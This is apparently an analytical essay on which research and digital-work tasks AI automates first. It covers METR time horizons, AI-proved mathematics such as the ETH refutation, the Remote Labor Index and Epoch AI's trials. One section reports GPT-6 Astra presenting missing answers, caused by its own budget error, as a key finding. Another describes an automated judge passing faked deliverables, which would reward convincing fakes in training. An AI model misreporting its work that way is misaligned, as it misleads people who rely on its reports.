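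In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results with this method in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set of tasks included much longer ones and some that were more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

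Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated how fast they would rise. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a working week. Within two months, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative.

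Models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks can be done entirely in text, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that digital inputs are sufficient for early automation.

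METR's tests of particular models give similar results. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial advance on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

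One likely cause is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, or training by scored attempts, which works best when a program can supply the scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. Progress on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, had not sped up similarly. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of test, though it also had too little earlier data to be confident. If that explanation is right, progress depends partly on whether a company has chosen to train for a task, as well as on whether a program can check it.

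Ease of checking may also explain how AI completes some very large jobs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days. A rewrite of this size would once have been a long project for a team. But a port begins with a working program, so engineers can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's and don't have to decide what the program should do. Designing a good evaluation involves far less text, but much of the work is deciding what to measure.

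### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's older tasks were becoming too easy, and long replacements are expensive to make and test on people. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often estimated how long they take people rather than measuring it. In June, the tasks METR used could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities.

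The trend is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92.

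Studies of researchers at work also have trouble measuring time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures how much AI helps. If a researcher starts four jobs and leaves them running, it is hard to know how many hours to count toward each.

Models also do much better on tests than companies see in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons and compared these with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the choice of benchmark tasks, which favours clear-cut problems that a program can score.

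That probably explains part of the gap. A real request may also depend on a conversation the agent never saw, or be impossible to fulfil, whereas benchmark designers usually make sure that a solution exists. The conversion is uncertain too, but only a very large error could produce a 33-fold gap. OpenAI's 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours also seems inconsistent with reports of models finishing a week's work. The companies' own records are the better guide to when AI will automate a research group's ordinary tasks.

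### What an experiment log leaves out

A log from a training run is about as digital as a research input can be. It typically records the loss (a measure of the model's error) at each step, training speed, hardware faults, test scores, settings and the code version. If the loss jumps at step 40,000, just after a machine fails, an AI agent can see both events in the log and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model.

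An experiment log usually doesn't record why someone started or stopped a run, or what result they expected. Suppose a new design reaches a loss of 2.31 where the old one reached 2.34, and somebody stops the run 60% of the way through. The researcher may have thought the gain was too small to pursue, or promising enough to justify a bigger test. A colleague may also have needed the machines. The log would contain the same numbers in each case, but the sensible next experiment depends on why the run was stopped.

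Some of the missing reasons are in chat messages and meeting notes, which an agent could read if it had access. Anthropic used Slack, other documents and work records to find out what tasks its researchers do. Other reasons are only in people's memories. Abandoned experiments are probably the worst documented, since few people write up an idea they have given up on.

Owen's interviewees thought that checking a log to see whether training was going well would be among the easier tasks to automate, and that deciding whether the results confirmed a hypothesis would be among the harder ones. Both tasks use the same log, but an agent checking a run mostly has to recognize known signs of trouble, while an agent interpreting the results has to know what the researcher was trying to find out and which other explanations are still possible.

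One interviewee described an agent that tries a method from a paper and fails. Either the method doesn't work or the agent made a coding mistake, and a report of the failure doesn't show which. This problem becomes more important as agents run more experiments. The worst bugs, according to another interviewee, produce mathematically wrong results without an error message, so the log looks normal.

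There is little good evidence on how well AI interprets results. The 79% success rate at OpenAI is for checking runs, which is a narrower job. Long Yue lists analysis of experimental results among the uses that grew most between January and August, but growth in use doesn't show that the analysis is accurate. METR observed Claude Mythos 5 choosing the wrong measures and information, which is more direct evidence, but it comes from only one task.

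A better test is possible for some kinds of interpretation. Owen's interviewees suggested giving an agent data from existing experiments and asking it to work out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training. Researchers could then compare the agent's prediction with the result of a larger run it had not seen. This test would not work for deciding whether an odd result is worth a month of work.

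The gaps in the record may also shrink. An agent that proposes and launches an experiment can save its reasons alongside the results, which busy people often fail to do. Agents can already provide some of the knowledge that researchers used to get by asking colleagues. OpenAI reports that agents are good at solving problems with its internal research systems. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

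Here is how four tasks from the same research project compare:

| | Writing experiment code | Monitoring a training run | Interpreting the results | Choosing what to run next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: existing code and a plan | Yes: live logs | Yes: logs and test scores | Mostly: past results and proposals |
| Digital output | Yes: code | Yes: an alert or a fix | Yes: a written analysis | Yes: a decision |
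| Automatic checking | Largely, though some bugs give no error | Largely: the run recovers or it doesn't | Little, except for predictions that a later run can test | Very little: the value may be unclear for months |
| Accessible context | Mostly | Mostly | Partly: the purpose is often missing | Partly: much depends on unwritten priorities |
| New data gathering | None | None beyond the run itself | None | None |
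| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Much of it, but OpenAI's agents fail most complex inference coding | Succeeds at 79% of checks at OpenAI | Helps often; accuracy poorly known | Contributes ideas; people decide |

The rows on digital form barely change from left to right, while those on checking and context change a good deal. Because checking and context change together, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

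### When the experiment itself is slow

AI can automate every human step of an experiment without making the experiment much faster. Suppose each experiment takes *L* days of human work, for writing the code and studying the results, and *C* days of computing. If AI makes the human part *s* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by

(*L* + *C*) / (*L*/*s* + *C*)

This cannot exceed 1 + *L*/*C*, however large *s* becomes. The limit is 1.4 for two days of work and five days of computing, and 3.5 for five days of work and two of computing.

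Researchers usually start other experiments while one is running, but the total supply of compute limits how many they can run. If a group has 1,000 chips and each experiment occupies 100 of them for five days, it can complete an average of two experiments a day. Adding a thousand agents doesn't raise that number unless they find a way to make each experiment use less compute.

They might well find one, by writing more efficient code or trying ideas on small models first. However, one of Owen's interviewees said some new training methods work on very large models but have never worked on small ones. A group that tested only on small models would discard them. Once labour is cheap and compute is scarce, most of the remaining gain comes from choosing better experiments, which AI does less reliably than writing the code for them.

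OpenAI's researchers already seem to have more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the compute devoted to those models' reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. OpenAI also recorded its highest number of experiments per researcher that month, but its supply of compute had grown too, so the record cannot be attributed to agents alone.

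So far, limits on compute do not seem to have cancelled the gains from automated labour. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

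Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the result as ruling out the strongest claims about compute, since extra labour has already produced roughly a doubling. Davidson still thinks compute could become the main limit later, especially if important improvements appear only at larger scales. This is reasonable because, in the simple formula above, a speed-up of 1.9 requires human work to have taken up at least 47% of the original cycle. A lab could reach that speed-up and still be unable to double its speed again.

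Slow experiments could delay automation as well as progress. To practise choosing a research direction, AI would have to run the research to see whether the choice was good, and each attempt would take weeks of computing. AI would therefore have very few examples to learn from, even though all the work would take place in files.

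## Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the strongest case for the prediction. A mathematician proves a theorem from definitions and earlier theorems, nearly all of them already digital, and needs no laboratory or participants. The proof is text, and a program can check every step if it is written in a formal language. In the second half of 2026, AI systems began solving open problems in mathematics at an unprecedented rate.

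*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and took the top 100. Of these, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem, on November 20 using internal Claude models.

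Mentions measure how much attention a problem gets, not its difficulty. They are also a fair guide only if they predate the solution, because a famous solution attracts papers of its own. Neither issue seems large enough to explain a jump from four in the best year to 32 in half a year.

Many of the results came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so by its count the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it was given. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

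All 4,000 problems came as text, and a program could in principle check a proof of any of them, yet the model solved fewer than a tenth of them. As with OpenAI's inference code, digital inputs and a good automatic test did not guarantee success. No person had solved these problems either, so the result does not show that the model falls short of a human standard.

AI's results in mathematics include much more than counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single object. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) had observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had solved almost all of its most famous problems by finding counterexamples. If AI could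 do only that, mathematics would be a weaker case, because a system can sometimes find a counterexample by searching and confirm it by calculation.

These percentages depend on what counts as a counterexample, and Gowers shows that this is less obvious than it sounds. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the claim that infinitely many odd numbers are exceptions, but nobody would call it a counterexample.

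### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition joins three of the variables, or their opposites, with "or". Trying all the choices takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for *n* variables, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers had found faster methods, but their worst-case time still grew like 2ᶜⁿ for some constant *c*.

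In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2ᶜⁿ. Nobody could prove it, but it was very useful. For example, it implied that no algorithm can find *k* mutually connected points in a large network much faster than by trying every group of *k* points.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The model produced an algorithm and a proof that it runs fast enough. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, set out the result, the exponential part of the running time is at most

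2^(*K* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *K* is a constant. The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any *c* that a defender of ETH could name. It shrinks very slowly. Taking *K* as 1 and logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in the algorithm's paper that the version with this bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could hold an input large enough for the algorithm to be faster than trying every possibility. Timing it therefore can't show a speedup, and the proof is the only evidence that there is one.

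OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

A checker verifies that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians asked about. Szeider did this for ETH and found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result.

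People still had plenty to do. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that are easier to follow but give a somewhat slower algorithm. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed a consequence for simulating another kind of computation. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the proof. Fortnow and Gasarch worked out that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. They also point out that results derived from ETH have lost their support but may still be true.

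### What the checker cannot check

A formal statement can contain errors that are easy to miss. Suppose someone formalizes a conjecture about all groups of a certain kind, but a slip in the definition means that no group qualifies. The formal statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

The website Left to Solve invites people to point their AI agents at any of 45,232 open problems. Press coverage on December 1 credited it with 2,616 solved problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) reports that thousands of the submissions the site's checker had accepted needed further judgement, and that reviewers had already classified many as answering the wrong question.

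Comparing statements takes much less work than reading proofs, provided the definitions are standard. One of OpenAI's October results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for a mistake. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that for the Riemann hypothesis itself, Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. The archive is too long for anyone to read in full, but a reliable checker makes reading it unnecessary.

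### Ease of checking as a rival explanation

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives a different reason to expect AI to do well at mathematics. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. Wei argues that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to verify, and that it will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

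Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good answer is, checking is fast, many answers can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank answers by quality. Formal proofs have the first four but not the last, because the proof checker Lean rejects a nearly correct proof just as it rejects nonsense. Splitting a proof into smaller lemmas helps, since the checker can confirm each one separately.

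Answers to some problems are easy to check even without a formal proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems, each with a purpose-built program that can test any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Nobody has found such a grid, but a laptop could check a candidate almost instantly.

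The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether everything that is easy to check is also easy to find, for a precise meaning of "easy". Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that if P equalled NP, there would be an efficient way to find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Wei's "law" is therefore an empirical claim about training AI, not a logical truth.

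Mathematics can't show whether AI automates tasks early because their inputs are digital or because a program can check the results, since formal proofs have both properties. Separating these explanations requires tasks with only one of the properties, such as checkable tasks without digital inputs or commissioned digital work that no program can score. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly divides alignment research by how easily people can evaluate it.

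Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof, so the model evidently found the other 58% without a program certifying the final argument. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The results without complete Lean proofs don't refute Wei's argument, which concerns training, because a model that learned to reason on problems with checkable answers could apply that skill to problems that nobody has formalized.

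### Why the proofs came in 2026

The history of mathematical proofs suggests that digital inputs alone are not enough for AI to automate a task early. Mathematicians have typed their papers on computers since the 1980s and posted them online since the early 1990s. ETH dates from 1999, and everything an AI system needed to understand the question was available as text soon afterwards, but the refutation took another 27 years.

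Expert expectations changed very late. In 2022, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field was a long way from his "dream task" of having AI fill in the details of one of his informal proofs and verify it. In January 2025, *Our Days Are Numbered* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2025) still placed AI systems that could verify well-written proofs in the "near future". Less than two years later, AI was also finding proofs, which Fortnow admits he had failed to imagine.

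The same is true of simpler tasks. According to djbinder, people were mocking leading models a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers consistently, even though multiplication is entirely digital and a pocket calculator can check the answer.

The timing is an equal problem for the rival explanation, which is based on automatic checking. The first computer proof checkers date from the late 1960s, and Lean from 2013, so programs could check formal proofs for about half a century before AI found important new ones. The models' ability changed shortly before 2026, along with the methods and compute that companies used to train them.

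A defender of the prediction can fairly reply that it concerns the order of automation, not its dates. If a task's inputs have been digital for decades, that can't explain why AI automated it in a particular year, but it can explain why the task was ready for AI when another wasn't. Once models could reason well enough, they could produce proofs without laboratory equipment, which a chemist would still have needed. A forecaster who knows that a task's inputs are digital can therefore infer that automating it doesn't depend on robots, but can infer very little about how soon it will happen.

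### Whether formal libraries decided which fields went first

The digital inputs that matter might be formal libraries such as Mathlib, which are much newer than the mathematical literature and cover some fields far better than others. If so, AI should have succeeded first in the fields these libraries covered best.

Computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems require, is a good field to look at because it is unusually hard to formalize. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives a short classic proof as an example. Claude had little trouble putting the proof's probabilistic core into Lean. The difficult part was a step so obvious that Fortnow hadn't mentioned it when writing out the proof. If a computer can run a test quickly, it can also quickly combine a string bit by bit with each of several others, run the test on each result and report whether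 any run succeeded. It is very laborious to prove in Lean that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do this quickly.

AI does not seem to need a good library to find proofs in this field. OpenAI's October release included a proof that randomness does not help computers with very small memories, written L = RL = BPL. The proof came without a Lean version, but OpenAI added one within days. The lack of ready-made definitions seems to have delayed the formal check without preventing the discovery.

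A rough count also suggests that theoretical computer science, the wider field that includes complexity, did about as well as expected from its share of important problems. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 families of results in the field, which is 11% of the release if each family corresponds to one of the 372 problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking by language models, assigns 57 of its 500 problems to the field, also 11%.

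This is only weak evidence against the library explanation. A proper test would compare success rates across fields, which would require knowing how many problems OpenAI's model attempted in each. Parts of theoretical computer science are also easier to formalize than complexity classes. For example, the release included a faster matrix multiplication method. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI had formalized that result from the start.

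### Explaining results and choosing problems

A correct proof can leave its readers with very little idea why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) describe how Fortnow, as a graduate student in 1985, spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he went to present it to his adviser, the adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow "had nothing".

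OpenAI seems to accept that its results have the same gap. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding to AI too.

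Institutions have started to test for understanding directly. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describes the conference's experimental rules for 2027. The committee believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) discusses a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to examine more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them.

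The rules show that people want authors to understand their own papers, which would be reasonable even if AI gave perfect explanations. They don't show that AI can't explain mathematics, and it already does some of the explaining. Fortnow suggests asking AI for help when stuck on a step, and thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model does. The rules are better evidence that mathematicians will keep explaining results to each other than that AI needs them to.

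Choosing problems is harder to assess, because no program can determine whether one list of problems is better than another. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians to judge how significant each problem was when it built its set of open problems, as its *About FrontierMath* explains. ProofAtlas instead had language models compare problems in pairs, and warns that the resulting ranking is not an expert consensus.

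| | Proving a stated conjecture formally | Explaining why a proof works | Choosing a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: definitions and earlier theorems | Yes: the proof | Mostly: published work and lists of problems |
| Digital output | Yes: a formal proof | Yes: an article or a talk | Yes: a decision |
| Automatic checking | Yes, except that people must check the statement | Very little | None |
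| Accessible context | Nearly all | Mostly, though some intuition is unwritten | Partly: unpublished ideas and personal taste |
| New data gathering | None | None | None |
| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Has proved some of the most famous conjectures; most hard open problems remain | Writes up proofs and answers questions; experts still organize groups to understand major results | Can rank problems; its judgement is hard to test |

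Some of the context for these choices has never been in any file. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) says he never wrote out a proof of what he considers his best theorem. He had already left academia when he announced it in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk. His second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Lean can confirm that proof, but it would also accept preliminaries that led nowhere, because it accepts any definition that makes formal sense, whether or not the definition is worth having.

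## Commissioned digital work that AI often fails

Commissioned work, unlike mathematics, can help separate the effect of digital inputs from the effect of automatic checking. Much of what clients and employers commission starts and ends in files, but a person has to judge whether the result is good enough. If digital inputs were enough for early automation, AI would already complete most of this work to a professional standard.

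### Real projects from freelancers

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The builders started with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

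Each project consists of the client's brief, all the files needed for the job and the version the professional delivered. The builders left out physical labour, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining projects therefore have digital inputs and outputs and don't require gathering new data.

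Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but chance could produce nearly the same figure because almost every project failed in the first tests. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The kinds of failure are a better reason to trust the low scores. Among the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, some of them childlike, and 35.7% were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. Corrupt or empty files were also common, and evaluators don't need fine judgement to reject those.

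In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed about 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early coverage gave 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains.

The score then more than doubled in four months. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

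Some of the rise up to July came from a better setup for the agents. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run) and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. But the models clearly mattered too. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same programs and the same kind of reviewer as Fable 5 but completed about half as many projects.

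The best model succeeds on 41.3% of the projects and fails about 141, and each failure is a counterexample to the claim that digital inputs are sufficient. The standard may be too high, since a second freelancer given the same brief might not always match the first one's work either. But the human score would have to be very far below 100% for 41.3% to be comparable to human performance.

### A bathroom from brief to failure

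One client wanted to redesign a bathroom and asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of the finished room. The agent received twelve files, including a scan of the official property plan, photographs of the site, and measurements.

The usual method is to work out the room's dimensions from the scan and the measurements, draw the plan, build a matching 3D model, and use software to generate pictures from the model. Each step depends on the one before, so if a wall is 20 centimetres too long in the plan, it will also be too long in the pictures, and the client may order a bath that doesn't fit.

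OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model. The 3D model was a misshapen set of blocks with no surface materials. A picture made this way can show a bath that would not fit in the room, so it is useless for planning.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 drew more accurate plans and built more detailed models. Fable 5's were the best, but the Center for AI Safety concluded that a client still wouldn't accept them as finished work.

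The inputs to this project were digital only because someone had already gone to the site with a camera and measured the room. Even if an agent had completed the project, it would have automated only the work that came after the data gathering.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety checked this by grouping the projects according to how long the professional took. The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

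Agents could not do some short jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game that runs in real time. Yet they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would have taken a person hours. With only about 15 successes for GPT-5.5 and 38 for Fable 5, the data could hide a mild decline in success on longer jobs. Still, what the work involves is probably a better guide than how many hours it takes to which design or audio projects AI will automate first.

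### An AI judge that passed too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. This was an AI agent that opened both deliverables in the relevant software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its pass threshold until its results for four older models matched the human evaluators' results. Then they used it on two newer models:

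| | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% | None, by design |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models much as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. But anyone relying on its scores would have thought AI could do nearly a fifth of the projects when it could do less than a tenth.

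The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the faked bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file, use the software and look at the shapes. An agent that can't build a proper model in that software often won't be able to inspect one either.

This could also slow down training. If a company used this judge to score a model's practice attempts, the training would reward convincing fakes along with good work, which wouldn't happen with a proof checker.

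### Tests on Epoch AI's own work

AI failures on the Remote Labor Index are only indirect evidence about research tasks, since projects such as bathroom design aren't research. Epoch AI's tests are more relevant because the organization's daily work is research and publishing.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that when the researcher Anson Ho first gave AI agents three tasks, in February, they failed all of them. One was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the official ones. Another was to write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start again. The last was to move a finished article from Google Docs into two publishing systems.

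In October, Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models received its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

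The staff scored the results with rubrics, which list what they would expect from a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

A task is fit to hand over only when the work meets every item, so a model can meet most of the items and still fail every task. If a task has ten items and a model meets each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that it meets all ten is *p*¹⁰, or about 1% when *p* is 0.65, 35% when *p* is 0.90 and 60% when *p* is 0.95. Real items aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier ones. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable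 experiments.

AI succeeded at none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch AI chose them. It had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its own work. If it keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, the remaining set will always look impossible to automate. The results are therefore useful as examples of individual failures, but they are a poor estimate of how much of Epoch AI's work AI can do.

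### A budget error reported as a finding

In a pilot experiment, a small trial run before a full study, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate several other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

Models tend to write more when a problem is hard, so a low limit on length cuts off more answers to hard problems than to easy ones. This error can make the models look bad at hard problems, and a reader who saw only the write-up would have no reason to doubt that result.

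GPT-6 Astra had chosen the budget itself, so it had the information it needed to check whether the runs had stopped at the limit. A program could also have counted the empty answers. But somebody still had to realize that they came from a fault in the experiment rather than from the models themselves. Owen's interviewees described nearly the same problem in 2024, when they worried about agents that couldn't tell a bad method from a coding mistake.

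Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index that month. It did much worse on Epoch AI's tasks, possibly because they depend more on research judgement and on knowing how the organization works.

### Much better results on GDPval

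AI does far better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose occupations that people mostly do on computers. They had a language model classify each occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, and considered an occupation only if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This left 44 well-paid occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task took an expert about seven hours on average.

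Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Epoch AI reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them.

On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2%. Both benchmarks consist of digital work that people compare with a professional's, so neither digital form nor the need for a human judge can explain why scores on the two benchmarks are so far apart.

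Length is an unlikely explanation too, since longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were no harder. The kind of output probably matters more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Freelance projects more often end in a 3D model or a video, where the agent has to get the details right in specialized software and then check the result visually.

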